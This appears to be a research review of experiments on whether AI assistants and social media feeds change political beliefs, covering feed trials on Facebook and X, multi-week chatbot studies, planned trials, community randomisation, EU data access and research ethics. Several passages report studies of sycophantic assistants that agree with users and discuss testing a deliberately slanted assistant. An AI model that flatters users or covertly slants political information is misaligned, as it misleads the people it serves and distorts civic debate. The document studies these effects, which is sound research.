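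Removing a platform completely sometimes has a measurable effect. Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who left Facebook in a 2018 trial became less polarised. In another trial, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced net votes for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. People who leave stop seeing the accounts they follow, whereas people who only change their feed setting still see them. For the same reason, the effect might be larger in a trial that took away an assistant completely than in one that only changed its settings.

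Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* summarises a ten-day trial on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues. The feeds of the 1,256 participants showed more, less or the usual amount of content expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw less of it felt warmer towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount.

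Several differences could explain the contrast with Meta's results. Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking of one kind of hostile post, while the Meta trial changed the order of the whole feed. They also measured feelings within days, and feelings may change back more easily than opinions about policy. The platforms and years differed too. Since nobody knows whether the 2-point changes lasted, they are weak evidence about what months of exposure would do.

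### Trials of AI assistants that lasted weeks

The clearest evidence that weeks of conversation with an AI can change a belief concerns beliefs about AI itself. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, altered the open-weight model Llama 3.1 to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned these versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At the end, belief that AI systems are conscious was 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale among people with the warmer versions than among those with the colder ones.

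In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had only one session with the AI. A month later, the difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.9 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kirk and colleagues conclude that it takes repeated conversations to change this belief. That is plausible, but the people who had daily conversations answered the survey right after their last one, while the others answered a month after their only session. One session may have had a similar effect that wore off. Surveying some of the daily users again a month after their last conversation would help to tell these explanations apart.

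In both trials, half of the participants debated British policy with an AI that argued an assigned side, and they rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. This design could show whether the effects of repeated political conversations build up. However, the main findings are about attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, and people don't ordinarily use an assistant that has been told to argue for a policy.

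Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found little sign that repeated agreement from an assistant makes people steadily surer of their views. In their three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a fourth group had no AI. People whose AI agreed with them were no more certain of their views than those whose AI stayed neutral, and their certainty did not grow over the three weeks. They were slightly less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70.

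The trial provides limited evidence about politics because its conversations were on personal topics and the AI forgot each one before the next. An assistant that remembers a user's political opinions could reinforce them more consistently.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. The type of chatbot and conversation they were assigned had no overall effect on their psychological and social wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but that may be because lonely people turn to chatbots more often.

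BallotBot comes closest to an access trial with political outcomes, because voters could keep using the chatbot or the ordinary guide after the first survey. The chatbot group initially answered 18% more of the in-depth questions correctly, but the two groups scored the same a week later, when everyone took a quiz without either tool. After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but with about 730 people per group, they could reliably detect only gaps of around 7 percentage points or more. The chatbot drew on the same official text as the guide, so the trial shows little about an assistant that chooses its own sources.

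### Trials that exist as plans

AEA RCT Registry's *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a far larger study in Latin America, scheduled to run from July to October 2025. The researchers planned to recruit 12,000 people and give different AI tools and news reports to 20 groups. Equal groups would have 600 people each, enough to detect a difference of about 0.16 SD between any two. Combining groups that received similar tools would let the researchers detect smaller effects.

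*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, by Ye-Rim Oh, proposes a study that is closer to ordinary use. One group would use an assistant freely for six months, a second would use the same assistant with instructions to present several perspectives, and a third would not receive it. Surveys at the start, after three months and at the end would measure opinions on eight to ten policy areas and feelings about the other party. The most useful comparison is between the two assistant groups. If free use makes people more extreme but the balanced version does not, the assistant's habit of agreeing with its users is a more likely explanation.

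Even if everyone kept to their assigned group, the trial would probably be too small. With 300 people per group and a correlation of 0.8 between surveys, the smallest effect it could reliably detect is about 0.14 SD, slightly larger than the effect of switching on X's algorithm.

### Randomising whole communities

All of these trials randomised individuals, so they missed any effect on non-users. Randomising whole towns can capture it.

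Suppose that average support for a policy is 50 in towns where nobody receives an assistant. In other towns, a random half of residents receive one, and support is 54 among them and 51 among their neighbours. The average in these towns is 52.5, so assistants raised it by 2.5 points. A researcher who looked only within these towns would see a 3-point gap and might conclude that assistants had raised the average by 1.5 points, because that comparison leaves out the 1 point that non-users gained.

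Assistants are now available in every town, so researchers would have to randomise encouragement rather than access, for instance by offering training in the libraries of 100 towns and not in 100 others. The difference in opinion between the two sets of towns would include the effect of what users passed on to their neighbours. Dividing that difference by the difference in use would not give the effect on compliers, the people who used an assistant because of the training, since some of the people whose opinions changed would never have used one.

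In Chen and Yang's trial in Beijing, students who read uncensored news passed some of what they learned to others, but the effect was small. It may be larger for AI assistants, since people discuss a surprising answer from a chatbot more freely than news that their government has banned.

### Who could run a large enough trial

AI companies have by far the easiest access to large samples. If a company with 1.2 billion weekly users assigned 1% of them to each of two model versions and 2% of those people answered a survey, it would have 240,000 answers per group. That is enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD, as long as the versions did not change who was willing to answer.

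The Washington Post has randomised AI answers among ordinary readers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed 37,561 people who searched the newspaper's website between 1 October and 7 November 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, while others also saw an AI-written answer above it. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often and opened 6% more articles. The share of readers who came across at least one of the most widely read topics rose from 37% to 55%.

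That increase depends on counting any answer on the screen as something the reader consumed. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the share was 35% with AI answers and 37% without. The newspaper also assigned groups by browser cookie, so someone who used both a phone and a laptop could have been in both groups. The trial ran through a presidential election but did not measure what people believed. A short survey of the same readers could have tested whether the answers changed their views of the candidates.

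Companies can also run such comparisons for years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used an experiment in which Facebook had shown no advertisements to a random subset of its users for nine years. They studied 53,083 users and found no significant difference in how much those with and without advertisements valued the service. An AI company could keep a small random group on a version of its assistant that declines to discuss candidates, and survey that group and other users every year.

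Independent researchers have fewer participants but do not need a company's permission. Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X offered to everyone. Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that used a language model to reorder X's posts as people scrolled. Martin Saveski, who worked on that trial, told Scientific American that the tool lets independent researchers do what only platforms could do before. A similar extension could add a standing instruction to the questions people ask a chatbot, though it would not affect conversations in a phone app. Researchers can also build their own assistant on an open-weight model, as Kirk and colleagues did, but they then have to persuade people to use it instead of their usual assistant.

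Independent researchers also have more limited data than companies do. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports of which feed they had used, whereas a company has exact records. Their sample was also too small to test reliably how effects differed between groups.

### Access to company data under EU law

European law may soon give outsiders access to some of these records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026), *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox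 Under Digital Services Act*, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet rely on the new obligations.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain how researchers' access to data will change. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by regulators can request data to study systemic risks, including harm to elections and civic debate. Under Article 40(12), other researchers, including those at non-profits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on the service. This second right may be of little use for studying beliefs, because conversations with ChatGPT are mostly private.

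It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers might get data about searches but not about the conversations in which people discuss their opinions.

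Access to data does not let researchers run experiments. But companies regularly test new versions on random groups of users, and a vetted researcher could ask for records of who received which version. If some of those users agreed to link their records to a survey, the researcher could estimate effects on belief without asking OpenAI to change anything. No one has yet tested whether regulators would approve such a request for ChatGPT. The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

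### Consent, conflicts of interest and unpublished results

An experiment on political opinions needs stronger consent than a test of a new button. In the X trial, participants agreed to take part, were paid and used settings available to any user. Under Oh's proposal, researchers would tell participants that the study concerns AI and political attitudes, and would store the topics of their questions but not the text.

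Such honesty can change the result, because warning people about persuasion makes them harder to persuade. Researchers can reduce this problem by describing the study more broadly, for example as one about technology and public affairs, and by placing the political questions within a longer survey. They should still tell participants if one version of the assistant has a deliberate slant.

Community trials raise a harder problem, because the neighbours whose opinions might change have not agreed to take part. Offering a town training in a widely used product seems acceptable to most people, but secretly giving the town an assistant that favours one party would not be, even if every user had signed a consent form. An ethical trial can therefore more easily test existing assistants, or a more balanced version of one, than measure the most harm a biased assistant could do.

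Companies have the best data and a financial interest in what it shows. Several of the researchers on the nine-year Facebook experiment worked at Meta, and OpenAI staff helped write the four-week chatbot study by Fang and colleagues. Their involvement does not make the findings wrong, and such studies may be impossible without the companies. But a company can decide which questions to ask, and it may never announce a trial if it dislikes the result. An agreement signed before the trial could let outside researchers choose which outcomes to measure, hold a copy of the data and publish whatever they find.

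Journals prefer striking effects and companies prefer reassuring ones, and either preference can distort the evidence. Public registration helps because it leaves a record that a trial was planned, so if the results never appear, other researchers at least know to ask about them. The AEA RCT Registry also preserves earlier versions of each entry, so anyone can see that the Latin American team went from six groups to 20 and from 10,000 participants to 12,000 before its trial's planned start.
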